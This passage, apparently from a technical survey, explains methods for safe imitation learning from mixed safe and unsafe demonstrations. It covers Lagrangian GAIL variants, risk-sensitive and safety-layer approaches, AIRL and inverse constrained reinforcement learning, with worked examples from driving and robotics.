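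MixGAIL also has no cost limit that specifies an acceptable collision rate. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\eta$ does not respond to collisions. One rule shrinks it on a fixed schedule, and the other shrinks it when the discriminator's reward is improving faster, even if the car is still hitting walls.

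## LGAIL and CCIL: imitation under a cost limit

Lagrangian generative adversarial imitation learning (LGAIL) replaces MixGAIL's shrinking bonus with a penalty for every unsafe step, and raises the penalty while the policy's average cost exceeds a limit. Cheng, Shen and colleagues published the method in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset* (2023), a journal article that followed a 2021 preprint. Shao and colleagues followed with CCIL, a cost-constrained Lagrangian method for users who can measure costs but don't know the limit. Both methods run the learner in the environment during training and need a sensor or rule that gives a cost for each step.

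### From a limit to a price

A learner with a cost limit $b$ has to solve GAIL's problem under the condition $J_c(\pi)\le b$. The Lagrangian form moves this condition into the objective:

$$\min_\pi\max_{D,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D(s,a))]+\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big)-\beta H(\pi).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_E$ is the expected total over the demonstrations, $\lambda$ is now the Lagrange multiplier, and $\beta$ is the weight on entropy. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the objective grows without bound as $\lambda$ rises, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is within the limit, the largest value the $\lambda$ term can take is zero, which leaves GAIL's objective. So the solution is the closest match to the demonstrators among the policies that meet the limit.

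Training alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, which makes sense only if swapping the minimum and maximum leaves the optimal value unchanged. GAIL's objective is convex in the occupancy measure and the expected cost is linear in it, so standard convex duality applies as long as some policy has an expected cost strictly below $b$. The objective is not convex in a neural network's parameters, and in practice training may not converge.

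The entropy term should be outside the bracket that $\lambda$ multiplies. The main text of Shao and colleagues puts it inside, but their appendix and their formula for LGAIL put it outside. If it were inside, the entropy bonus would vanish whenever $\lambda$ fell to zero, and a more random policy would lower $\lambda$ as if it were safer. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which set the weight on the policy's entropy to zero.

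With the discriminator and multiplier held fixed, the policy's reward for each step is

$$r(s,a)=-\log D(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a).$$

The 70/30 pool shows how large $\lambda$ may have to be. Suppose its safe and unsafe runs follow two separate routes of 1,000 steps each, with total costs of 10 and 60, and the cost limit is 15. Plain GAIL would take the unsafe route 30% of the time. To meet the limit, the policy can take it at most 10% of the time, since $0.9\times10+0.1\times60=15$. At that rate, the best discriminator outputs 0.25 on the unsafe route and 0.56 on the safe one, which gives rewards of 1.39 and 0.58 per step. The unsafe route's total reward is about 811 higher and its total cost is 50 higher, so the two routes have equal reward after the cost penalty when $\lambda$ is about 16.

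At this solution the discriminator still gives the unsafe route a higher reward, because the policy takes it less often than the demonstrators did. The multiplier has to stay near 16 to offset this. If it faded as MixGAIL's bonus does, the policy would drift back to taking the unsafe route 30% of the time.

### One round of training

Each round starts as in GAIL, by running the current policy and taking a gradient step on the discriminator. The discriminator's update does not use costs.

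The policy update uses advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state. One value network predicts future discriminator rewards and another predicts future costs, and together they give a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$. Trust region policy optimisation then makes actions more likely or less likely according to

$$A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a).$$

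The multiplier moves last. Its gradient is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, so with learning rate $\alpha$ the update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-b)\big).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the rate is 0.01, the policy's cost is 40 and the limit is 25, the update raises $\lambda$ to $0.5+0.01\times15=0.65$. For an action with a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5, this lowers the score from $0.3-0.5\times0.5=0.05$ to $0.3-0.65\times0.5=-0.025$. Because the score is now negative, training makes the action less likely instead of more likely.

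Shao and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.01 and update it with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady overshoot of 150 raises $\lambda$ barely faster than one of 15. At their learning rate of 0.05, $\lambda$ would take more than 300 rounds to reach 16, the value in the two-route example.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier is a running total of past overshoots, so it reacts late. Suppose the cost in the worked example falls from 40 to 33, 26 and then 21, while the multiplier goes from 0.65 to 0.73, 0.74 and 0.70. The multiplier is still close to its peak when the policy is already under the limit, so the policy keeps getting more cautious than it needs to be. Later the multiplier falls too far and the cost climbs again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a dilemma in choosing the rate, because a slow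 multiplier leaves the policy in violation and an aggressive one makes it overly conservative.

Some researchers treat this as a control problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's 2020 controller also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast that excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost, and its method includes the plain update and the 2020 controller as special cases.

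Solving for the best multiplier exactly works worse than updating it in small steps. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the best $\lambda$ is zero if the policy is under the cost limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. The multiplier therefore jumps between these two values, which Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a "bang-bang" response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method replaces the linear objective with one that avoids these jumps, and it met the average cost limit in all six of their test settings.

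These fixes come from reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. In LGAIL and CCIL, the discriminator also changes the reward every round, so the multiplier has to offset an incentive that keeps changing.

### Who sets the limit

Cheng and colleagues consider the case where one set of demonstrations may be needed for applications with different safety requirements. A policy that is only as safe as the demonstrators is not safe enough for an application with a stricter limit. In LGAIL the user sets the cost limit $b$, so the same demonstrations can produce a cautious policy or a more permissive one. The demonstrations don't need recorded costs, because the constraint applies only to the learner's steps.

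According to Shao and colleagues, the LGAIL work used limits lower than the cost of any demonstration. Every demonstration was therefore unsafe by that standard, and the learner had to find lower-cost behaviour by trial and error. Cheng and colleagues also analyse convergence and safety mathematically, and conclude that LGAIL can adapt to prescribed limits and learn a safe policy from one expert dataset. This can only hold for limits that some policy can meet, which depends on the environment and not on the demonstrations.

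CCIL replaces $b$ with the demonstrators' average cost, $J_c(\pi_E)$, which includes the unsafe runs and is 25 on the 70/30 pool. A perfect imitator always meets this limit, so the multiplier would settle at zero and CCIL would give the same policy as GAIL.

The constraint therefore matters only to the extent that imitation is imperfect, but it is still useful because a policy can act much like the demonstrators and have a much higher cost. Many cost functions assign 1 to any action above a threshold and 0 to any action below it. If the demonstrators stay just under the threshold, slightly larger actions make safe steps unsafe but may barely change the discriminator's output.

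### MALM and CVAG

Shao and colleagues propose two alternatives to relying on the plain multiplier update. MALM, a meta-gradient method, splits each batch of the learner's steps into 70% for training and 30% for validation. It first updates the policy, discriminator and multiplier on the training part, as CCIL does. It then adjusts $\lambda$ again on the validation part by a gradient step that reduces

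$$L(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\big(A_r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=\mathbb{E}[A_r c]/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$. When the cost is either 0 or 1, this is the average reward advantage of the unsafe steps. The second adjustment therefore moves $\lambda$ towards the value that cancels what an unsafe step typically gains from the discriminator. It uses current rewards to do this, which the plain update does not.

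However, this loss does not include the cost limit. If unsafe steps have a low or negative reward advantage, the adjustment lowers $\lambda$ even while the policy is over the limit. The two updates can then balance each other while the cost is still above the limit.

CVAG (cost-violation-based alternating gradient) uses no multiplier, so it avoids the problem of setting one. If the policy's average cost in a round is at or below the demonstrators' average, the policy update uses only the reward advantage. If it is above, the update uses only the cost advantage, with no imitation term. However, a policy near the limit alternates between the two updates, which may undo each other.

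### Results on twelve tasks

Shao and colleagues tested these methods on six Safety Gym tasks and six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. Safety Gym supplies its own costs. For the other tasks, they added a cost of 1 for each step with an excessively large action, strong contact forces or excessive speed. Every method received ten demonstrations per task and ran with five random seeds. LGAIL's cost limit was 90% of the lowest cost among the demonstrations.

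The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the demonstrators' return, and its overshoot, which is how far its average cost exceeded theirs. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and CarButton1 is a Safety Gym task in which a wheeled robot presses buttons.

| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: overshoot | CarButton1: return | CarButton1: overshoot | Mean return, 12 tasks | Tasks with no overshoot |
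|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 71% | 392.94 | 57% | 0.07 | 57% | 5 |
| GAIL | 95% | 392.12 | 61% | 18.01 | 83% | 0 |
| LGAIL | 52% | 1.08 | 59% | 13.28 | 70% | 4 |
| CCIL | 44% | 0 | 58% | 1.32 | 73% | 5 |
| MALM | 81% | 0 | 52% | 13.29 | 75% | 6 |
| CVAG | 53% | 0 | 42% | 0 | 65% | 7 |

GAIL recovered the most return but exceeded the demonstrators' cost on every task. On HalfCheetah, it recovered 95% of the demonstrators' return but averaged about 940 unsafe steps per run, compared with their 548. MALM removed the overshoot on that task and kept 81% of the return, much more than the other constrained methods. On CarButton1, MALM overshot by 13.29 and recovered less return than plain CCIL. CVAG stayed within the limit most often but gave up more return, and on one task with a four-legged robot it recovered only 6%.

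LGAIL's results are hard to explain by its cost limit. Its objective differs from CCIL's only in that limit, which was lower, so its costs should have been lower too. Yet in six of the twelve tasks, its cost exceeded the demonstrators' average by more than CCIL's did. The most likely explanation is that training was unstable and five seeds were too few to average out the variation. The smaller differences between MALM, CCIL and CVAG are therefore uncertain too.

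Shao and colleagues also rank the methods by a combined score, defined as the fraction of return recovered minus 1.2 times the relative overshoot. Their published values don't fit that definition. On the four-legged Ant robot, GAIL recovered 95.6% of the return and exceeded the cost limit of 653 by 242. That should give a score of 0.51, but the reported score is −0.69, which is 1.2 lower. The score for cloning on the Walker2d task is also 1.2 too low. For policies over the limit, the calculation seems to have multiplied 1.2 by the full ratio of the policy's cost to the limit, instead of by the excess alone. A 1% overshoot would then lower the score by about 1.2, so the separate figures for return and overshoot are a better way to compare the methods.

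None of these tasks used mixed-safety data. Shao and colleagues generated the demonstrations by solving a constrained reinforcement learning problem, and their costs varied little. On HalfCheetah, the average cost was 548 with a standard deviation of 8, whereas in the 70/30 pool the average would be 25 with a standard deviation of 23. The experiments show that a multiplier can stop an imitator from exceeding the demonstrators' cost, but not how well it would work with a mix of careful and reckless demonstrators or with a limit well below their average cost.

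### Rare, severe runs under an average limit

Even a multiplier that works perfectly controls only the average cost. In the two-route example, the policy that meets the limit of 15 still takes the route with a cost of 60 in one run out of ten. This may be acceptable for a factory robot that occasionally brushes a shelf, but for a car, one of those runs could end in a collision.

One option is to give each state its own multiplier, so that a dangerous state carries a large penalty even if the rest of the run is safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network producing these multipliers oscillates even more than a single multiplier does, and can wrongly penalise safe states near hazards. Its remedy is to add immediate feedback to the delayed multiplier. In imitation learning, researchers have tried constraining the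 worst runs, blocking unsafe actions, and correcting the policy's actions during training.

### Matching the demonstrators' worst runs

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. For a run's total cost $C$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

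Their learner should have a low average cost and a CVaR no higher than the expert's. The cost is the expert's unknown cost function, and there is no separate safety signal, so the algorithm uses the discriminator's cost instead. It scores each run by its total discriminator cost and gives extra weight to the worst runs. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a weight of 0.5 on CVaR, a run in the worst 30% counts about 2.7 times as much as a run outside that group.

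Lacotte and colleagues also prove that GAIL's usual matching can miss differences in the tail. If two occupancy measures differ by $\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, the worst-case gap between their CVaRs is at least $\delta/\alpha$. For example, if two policies differ only in their worst 1% of runs, where one's cost is 100 higher, their average costs differ by 1 but their average costs over those runs differ by 100.

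Lacotte and colleagues tested their risk-sensitive version of GAIL on four simulated tasks with added noise. In pole balancing, GAIL's average score was 89% of the expert's, but its average over the worst 30% of runs was only 37% of the expert's. The risk-sensitive version raised the second figure to 71%. The gains were smaller on the other tasks, and none of the methods came close to the expert at swinging up a pendulum. The advantage became statistically significant only when they averaged over the best ten of the last hundred policies, chosen separately for each measure. Someone deploying a single policy could not choose a different one for each measure.

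The method also needs more data, because only runs in the tail can be used to estimate it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, while the original GAIL experiments used between 1 and 20. With mixed data, the method has the same weakness as CCIL. The worst 30% of the 70/30 pool are exactly the unsafe runs, so the pool's CVaR is 60, and a policy that always follows the costly route would satisfy the constraint.

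### A safety layer inside the policy

In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) require every action to be safe instead of limiting the total cost. They call an action safe if, after taking it, the vehicle still has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other vehicles do, within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. The manoeuvres they check include emergency braking and simple swerves.

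The policy first proposes an action, such as a certain amount of braking and steering. The program divides the range of possible actions into a grid of boxes and works out which boxes contain only safe actions. It can do this by checking one point in each box, because a small change in the action has a limited effect on the distance to other vehicles. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the vehicle carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, a safety layer shifts the action into the nearest safe box. If no box is safe, the vehicle carries out the escape manoeuvre it stored at the previous step.

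The shift from box to box is simple enough that the probability of each final action has an exact formula. GAIL needs this probability to update the policy, so the layer can stay in place during training. Training an ordinary GAIL policy and adding the layer afterwards is equally safe, but Geiger and Straehle prove that the two approaches can differ greatly in how well they imitate.

Suppose the trained policy has a small chance $\delta$ of drifting out of its lane at each step. Without the layer, it would steer back using a manoeuvre that the layer forbids, so the layer sends the car onto the hard shoulder instead. The car stays there because the policy never learned how to leave. Over $T$ steps, the expected time on the shoulder is roughly $\delta T^2/2$. With $\delta=0.001$, that is about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200. A policy trained with the layer would have encountered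 the shoulder during training and learned to leave or avoid it. Its imitation error is at most $2\varepsilon T$ times the largest cost per step, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the demonstrator's after training. This error grows at most linearly with the length of the run, whereas adding the layer after training can make the error grow quadratically.

The proof assumes a demonstrator who always acts safely. Geiger and Straehle expect an even larger difference with unsafe demonstrators, because the layer would then intervene more often. The safety guarantee does not depend on the demonstrations, so unsafe ones cannot weaken it.

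They tested the method on about 1,500 car trajectories recorded by drones over a highway. The program controlled one car while the others replayed their recorded paths. GAIL crashed or left the road in 11% or 13% of runs, depending on the type of policy network. Adding a penalty for collisions did not help, with rates of 11% and 22%. There were no crashes with the safety layer, whether it was used during training or added only afterward. The layer made imitation less accurate. With the simpler network, the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.47 to 0.59 when the policy was trained with the layer, and to 0.60 when the layer was added after training. The theoretical advantage of training with the layer therefore made little difference in these four-second comparisons.

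The method needs a model of how the vehicle moves and reliable bounds on what other road users can do. Preparing for the worst case can make a car too cautious to merge into traffic that human drivers handle easily. The grid limits the method to a few action dimensions (two in this test) because the number of boxes multiplies with each extra dimension.

### Correcting actions during training

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (October 2026) aim to train a policy that is safe without a filter at run time. They use behavioural cloning instead of a discriminator. Several safety steps follow each imitation step. In each safety step, a filter finds the safe action nearest to the network's output, and the update moves the output towards that action.

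Keeping the two kinds of step separate avoids a problem with ordinary penalties. The gradient of a squared-distance penalty shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the safe set. If imitation still pushes the policy outwards at the boundary, no finite penalty weight can hold it there. Cao and Borrelli show that the remaining violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the weight, but a larger weight also requires smaller learning steps. LGAIL's penalty avoids this problem because it is linear in the expected cost, so its slope stays the same up to the limit.

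The main test was a simulated car race with an automated expert that broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 episodes. An episode counted as a violation if the car ever strayed too far from the centre line or turned more than 90 degrees from the line's direction.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the expert's filtered actions | 6.7% | 5.189 |
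| Penalty with its weight set by a multiplier | 12.8% or 15.6% | 5.178 or 5.201 |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The interleaved method matched the lap time of ordinary cloning with far fewer violations. The poor result for the multiplier does not directly test LGAIL, because that multiplier was applied to the distance to the filter's safe action rather than to an expected total cost. In the second row, which matters more for mixed data, the policy broke the limits in one episode in fifteen even though every training label was a safe action.

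Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the states in the training data. Their experiments used DAgger, a procedure in which the learner increasingly drives the car itself and the expert labels the states it reaches. A learner that has taken safety steps reaches different states, where the expert's labels are more useful. When they trained a new policy by plain cloning on data from one interleaved run, it violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 when the data came from a plain cloning run. This limits the method's use with a fixed set of recordings, where no expert can label new states.

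### Imitation as the constraint

All the methods with a multiplier on safety cost need someone to measure that cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, drop this requirement but assume that the learner knows the task reward. Their algorithm, SCOPIL, maximises that reward and puts the multiplier on the distance from the demonstrations. With the entropy terms left out, the problem is

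$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim E}\big[-\log\pi(a|s)\big]\le\delta.$$

The left side of the constraint is the ordinary cloning loss, averaged over the recorded pairs. The multiplier rises while this loss is above the constraint's bound and falls once it is below. The policy can then increase its reward, as long as it stays close to the demonstrations. SCOPIL has no discriminator and never estimates a cost, but it runs the policy in the environment.

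Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL in a simulated maze, where the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing certain lines and circles. With 40 demonstrations, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.99 for a learner that only maximised reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a method for learning the hidden cost function from the demonstrations, averaged 1.54 and used eight times as many training steps. SCOPIL earned somewhat less reward than either of the other methods. In a harder maze with nine constraints, its average rose to 1.71 violations per game.

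The demonstrators in this test deliberately respected the constraints, apart from one or two early violations. The cloning loss treats every recorded action as correct, so with the 70/30 pool a rising multiplier would push the policy to imitate the unsafe runs as well as the safe ones.

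## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards and constraints

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but it also produces a reward function that can be reused after training. An engineer could add a penalty to this reward, or use it to train a robot with a different body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) presented the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that GAIL's discriminator is useless as a reward after training, because at the optimum it outputs one half for every state-action pair.

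Other researchers infer a constraint instead of a reward from demonstrations. Both approaches treat the demonstrators' behaviour as evidence of what is good or allowed, which is a problem when some demonstrators behaved unsafely.

### A discriminator built around a reward

GAIL's discriminator can be any classifier. AIRL gives it a fixed form,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)},$$

in which $f$ is the only part that the discriminator learns. The program already knows $\pi(a|s)$, the current policy's probability of the action. Here $D$ is high for the demonstrator, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The policy's reward is

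$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s),$$

because $D$ and $1-D$ have the same denominator, which cancels. Averaged over the policy's own actions, $-\log\pi$ is its entropy. The policy therefore maximises its total $f$ plus a bonus for randomness, and $f$ plays the part of an ordinary reward.

With the best possible discriminator, the same expression equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, the reward is 1.10. In the opposite case it is −1.10, where GAIL's reward would still be positive. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, this reward is zero everywhere, but $f$ still varies. An output of one half requires $e^f=\pi$, so

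$$f^*(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s).$$

Fu and colleagues show that this is the action's advantage under the demonstrator's reward, if the demonstrator was maximising both that reward and entropy.

### Separating the reward from the environment

The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it may fail in another one. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start state, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ leads to state B. The original reward function gives 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A second function gives these rewards on departure instead, 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, and nothing for returning. Under either function, the learner keeps choosing $a$. If the environment changes so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A, the learner still goes to A under the original reward but goes to B under the second.

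The two functions differ by a potential-based shaping term, the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved cannot change the best policy. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't show which function is the true one. AIRL deals with this by splitting $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $g$ depends only on the state and should contain the reward, while $h$ absorbs the shaping.

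Fu and colleagues prove that this split recovers the true reward $r$, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, training reaches the optimum, and every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

The proof is short. At the optimum, $f$ equals $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the value of each state under the best policy. Setting the two expressions for $f$ equal and rearranging gives

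$$g(s)-h(s)-r(s)+V(s)=\gamma\big[V(s')-h(s')\big].$$

The left side depends only on the current state, so $V-h$ must have the same value at every state that can come next. The links extend this to all states, so $V-h$ is constant, and therefore $g-r$ is too. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every run has the same length, but if a collision ends the run, it changes how much the learner loses by crashing.

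Fu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This requirement excludes many safety costs. For example, several of the tasks used to test CCIL had a cost for excessively large actions, which no function of the state alone can express.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage. After the transitions were changed, a policy trained on that advantage did barely better than a random one.

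A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130, well below the 316 of a policy trained on the true reward. But the policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59 and did not move the robot forwards.

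When the environment does not change, restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower performance. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,643. Across four standard tasks, unrestricted AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

### What AIRL recovers from mixed data

Suppose that a pool contains 100 recordings of a car reaching a red light. The car brakes in 70 of them and runs the light in 30, and each recording ends there. At the optimum,

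$$f(\text{brake})-f(\text{run})=\log 0.7-\log 0.3\approx 0.85.$$

The reward AIRL recovers from the drivers' behaviour favours braking by only 0.85. An entropy-seeking policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^f$, so it still runs the light 30% of the time and is no safer than the drivers.

Giving the reward more weight relative to the entropy would help in this pool. Doubling $f$ lowers the rate of running the light from 30% to about 16%, but only because most of the drivers braked. If 70% had run the light, doubling $f$ would raise the rate to about 84%.

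If the violation is measurable, a better option is to subtract a penalty from $f$ and train again. Cutting the rate to 1% requires widening the gap between the two actions to $\log 99$, or 4.60, which takes a penalty of about 3.75. Tuning a Lagrange multiplier can find this penalty, and is easier here than in LGAIL because the recovered reward stays fixed while the multiplier changes. However, Fu and colleagues warn that a reward taken from the end of training can be hard to learn from, since the discriminator has adapted to the latest policy and may no longer detect what was wrong with earlier ones. They reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

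*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "constrained inverse reinforcement learning" for work that builds known constraints into the search for a reward. Labels on whole trajectories can also help. Islam learned rewards from medical and tutoring records, partly by comparing them with recorded failures (*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, 2026). Adding suboptimal records improved the policies if the method ranked those records by quality, but otherwise made the policies worse.

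### Why one reward may not explain a mixture

AIRL assumes that the demonstrations come from a policy that is optimal for some reward. A mixture of careful and reckless drivers may not be optimal for any useful reward. If we ignore the entropy term, a mixture of two policies earns the weighted average of their rewards. If one driving style earned more than the other, that style alone would earn more than the mixture. The mixture can therefore be optimal only if both styles earn the same reward, in which case the reward gives no reason to drive carefully.

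With the entropy term, every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for at least one reward, namely $\log\pi$. But that reward depends on the action and may not transfer. A state-only reward can fail to fit the mixture at all. Imagine two streets that lead to the same junction, where a driver from either street can stop at the line or enter on red. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the odds of stopping are

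$$\frac{\pi(\text{stop})}{\pi(\text{enter})}=e^{\gamma[V(\text{stopped})-V(\text{entered})]},$$

which are the same for both streets. If careful drivers mostly use the first street and reckless drivers the second, the pool might stop 70% of the time on one and 30% on the other. No state-only reward produces both figures.

Like GAIL's imitator, AIRL's policy can switch styles partway through a trip. Suppose each trip passes two red lights, and 70 of 100 drivers stop at both while the other 30 run both. The policy runs each light independently 30% of the time, so it stops at both in 49% of trips. The share of trips with at least one violation therefore rises from 30% in the demonstrations to 51%.

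### From rewards to constraints

A penalty in the reward can stop working when the task changes. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a shortcut that earns 10 points and a longer route that earns 9. The demonstrators always take the longer route because the shortcut crosses a forbidden place. A penalty of 1.5 for crossing that place explains their choice, since it reduces the shortcut's value to 8.5. But if the longer route later earns only 8, the learner takes the shortcut. A constraint that rules out the forbidden place keeps the learner on the longer route in both cases.

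*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some problems no reward can replace the constraint. Suppose the costly route in the earlier two-route example is faster. The best permitted policy then takes it 10% of the time. Without the constraint, any reward that makes this mixture optimal must give both routes equal value, so always taking the costly route is also optimal, even though its cost is four times the limit.

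Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint directly. It usually takes the task reward as given, since otherwise many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour. The algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint estimate and tightening that estimate to exclude high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided.

An early version, which the survey traces to Scobee and Sastry, assumes that demonstrators choose an allowed trajectory $\tau$ with probability

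$$p(\tau\,|\,C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{r(\tau')}},$$

where $C$ is the set of forbidden states or actions. The algorithm looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Add a third route worth 5 points to the example above. With nothing forbidden, the model gives the demonstrated route a probability of 27%. Forbidding the shortcut raises this to 98%. Forbidding the third route as well would add less than 2 percentage points, so a small charge for each extra prohibition keeps it open.

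### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), extend this idea to costs that add up over a run. Given a known reward $r$ and a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate cost functions, they seek

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_E)\ \text{ for every } c\in\mathcal F,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward. The learner should earn as much as possible while being at least as safe as the demonstrators, whichever cost function is the true one. Each round has two steps:

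1. Train the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current candidate is no more than the demonstrators' cost. This is a constrained reinforcement learning problem, and a Lagrange multiplier can solve it.
2. Choose a new candidate that gives high costs to all the policies trained so far and low costs to the demonstrators.

The second step acts as a discriminator because it finds a function that separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators'. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true cost function is among the candidates, one of the constraints found during the rounds yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators. That policy's true cost exceeds theirs by at most an amount that shrinks as the rounds continue.

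In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run while keeping its speed below 0.75. The researchers hid this limit from the algorithm and restricted it to constraints linear in speed. Over about 15 rounds, the inferred limit converged to the true one. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact limit, but its policy still received more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe.

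Recovering a constraint is harder when it is represented by a neural network. An entropy-seeking learner visits every place with some probability, so the algorithm can improve its objective by forbidding every place the demonstrators didn't visit. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. They tested this in a ten-by-ten grid maze, where the robot could pass through walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task put walls in 15 open cells and blocked seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten separately trained constraints still put walls in 16 open cells. One network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the grid exactly.

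Guaranteed recovery would take far more data. Kim and colleagues show that identifying an arbitrary cost function exactly requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must have restricted each of those policies. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions would require 400 such policies. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that with enough sampled tasks the learner is nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average across new tasks of the same kind.

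### How violations weaken an inferred constraint

These methods infer constraints from what the demonstrators did not do, so a violation in the data removes some of the evidence. The effect is most severe when constraints are absolute prohibitions, because these cannot forbid anything that appears in a demonstration. If even one driver runs the red light, the learner cannot infer the rule against it. The learner could then do worse than a plain imitator. If running the light saves time and the reward favours speed, nothing prevents the learner from running it every time, although only 30% of the drivers did.

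Kim and colleagues' game degrades more gradually. With the same pool, a learner rewarded only for saving time runs the light every time. If running the light has a cost of 1, the learner's average cost is 1 and the drivers' is 0.3, a wide enough gap for the algorithm to still find the right cost function. But like CCIL, it sets the cost limit at the drivers' average, so the learner may run the light 30% of the time.

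The multi-task version sets the limit to zero and allows only cost functions under which every group of demonstrators has an average cost of at most zero. This excludes a function that only penalizes running the light, because the drivers' average cost would be 0.3. A function that also assigns a negative cost to braking could bring their average down to zero and qualify, but it would allow the learner to run the light 30% of the time too.

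Similarly, the survey by Liu and colleagues reports that the share of constraint-violating trajectories significantly affects constraint inference from stored data, and it lists reliable inference in that setting as an open problem.

### Separate constraints for separate groups

Sometimes demonstrators differ because they follow different rules. A lorry needs a longer following distance than a car, so a single constraint would be wrong for at least one of them. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023), Qiao, Liu and colleagues sort the demonstrations into groups and infer a constraint for each. The demonstrations don't need labels, but the learner must know the task reward.

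The algorithm trains a density model to estimate how often each type of agent visits each state-action pair. It then assigns each demonstration to the type that makes the whole trajectory most probable. Judging whole trajectories is more reliable than judging single steps, because agents of different types often take the same action. If careful drivers brake at 95% of red lights and reckless drivers at 20%, braking at one red light favours the careful type by about 5 to 1, and braking at three in a row favours it by about 107 to 1. The algorithm next infers a constraint for each group and trains a policy that takes the type as an input. New trajectories from that policy improve the density model, and the cycle repeats.

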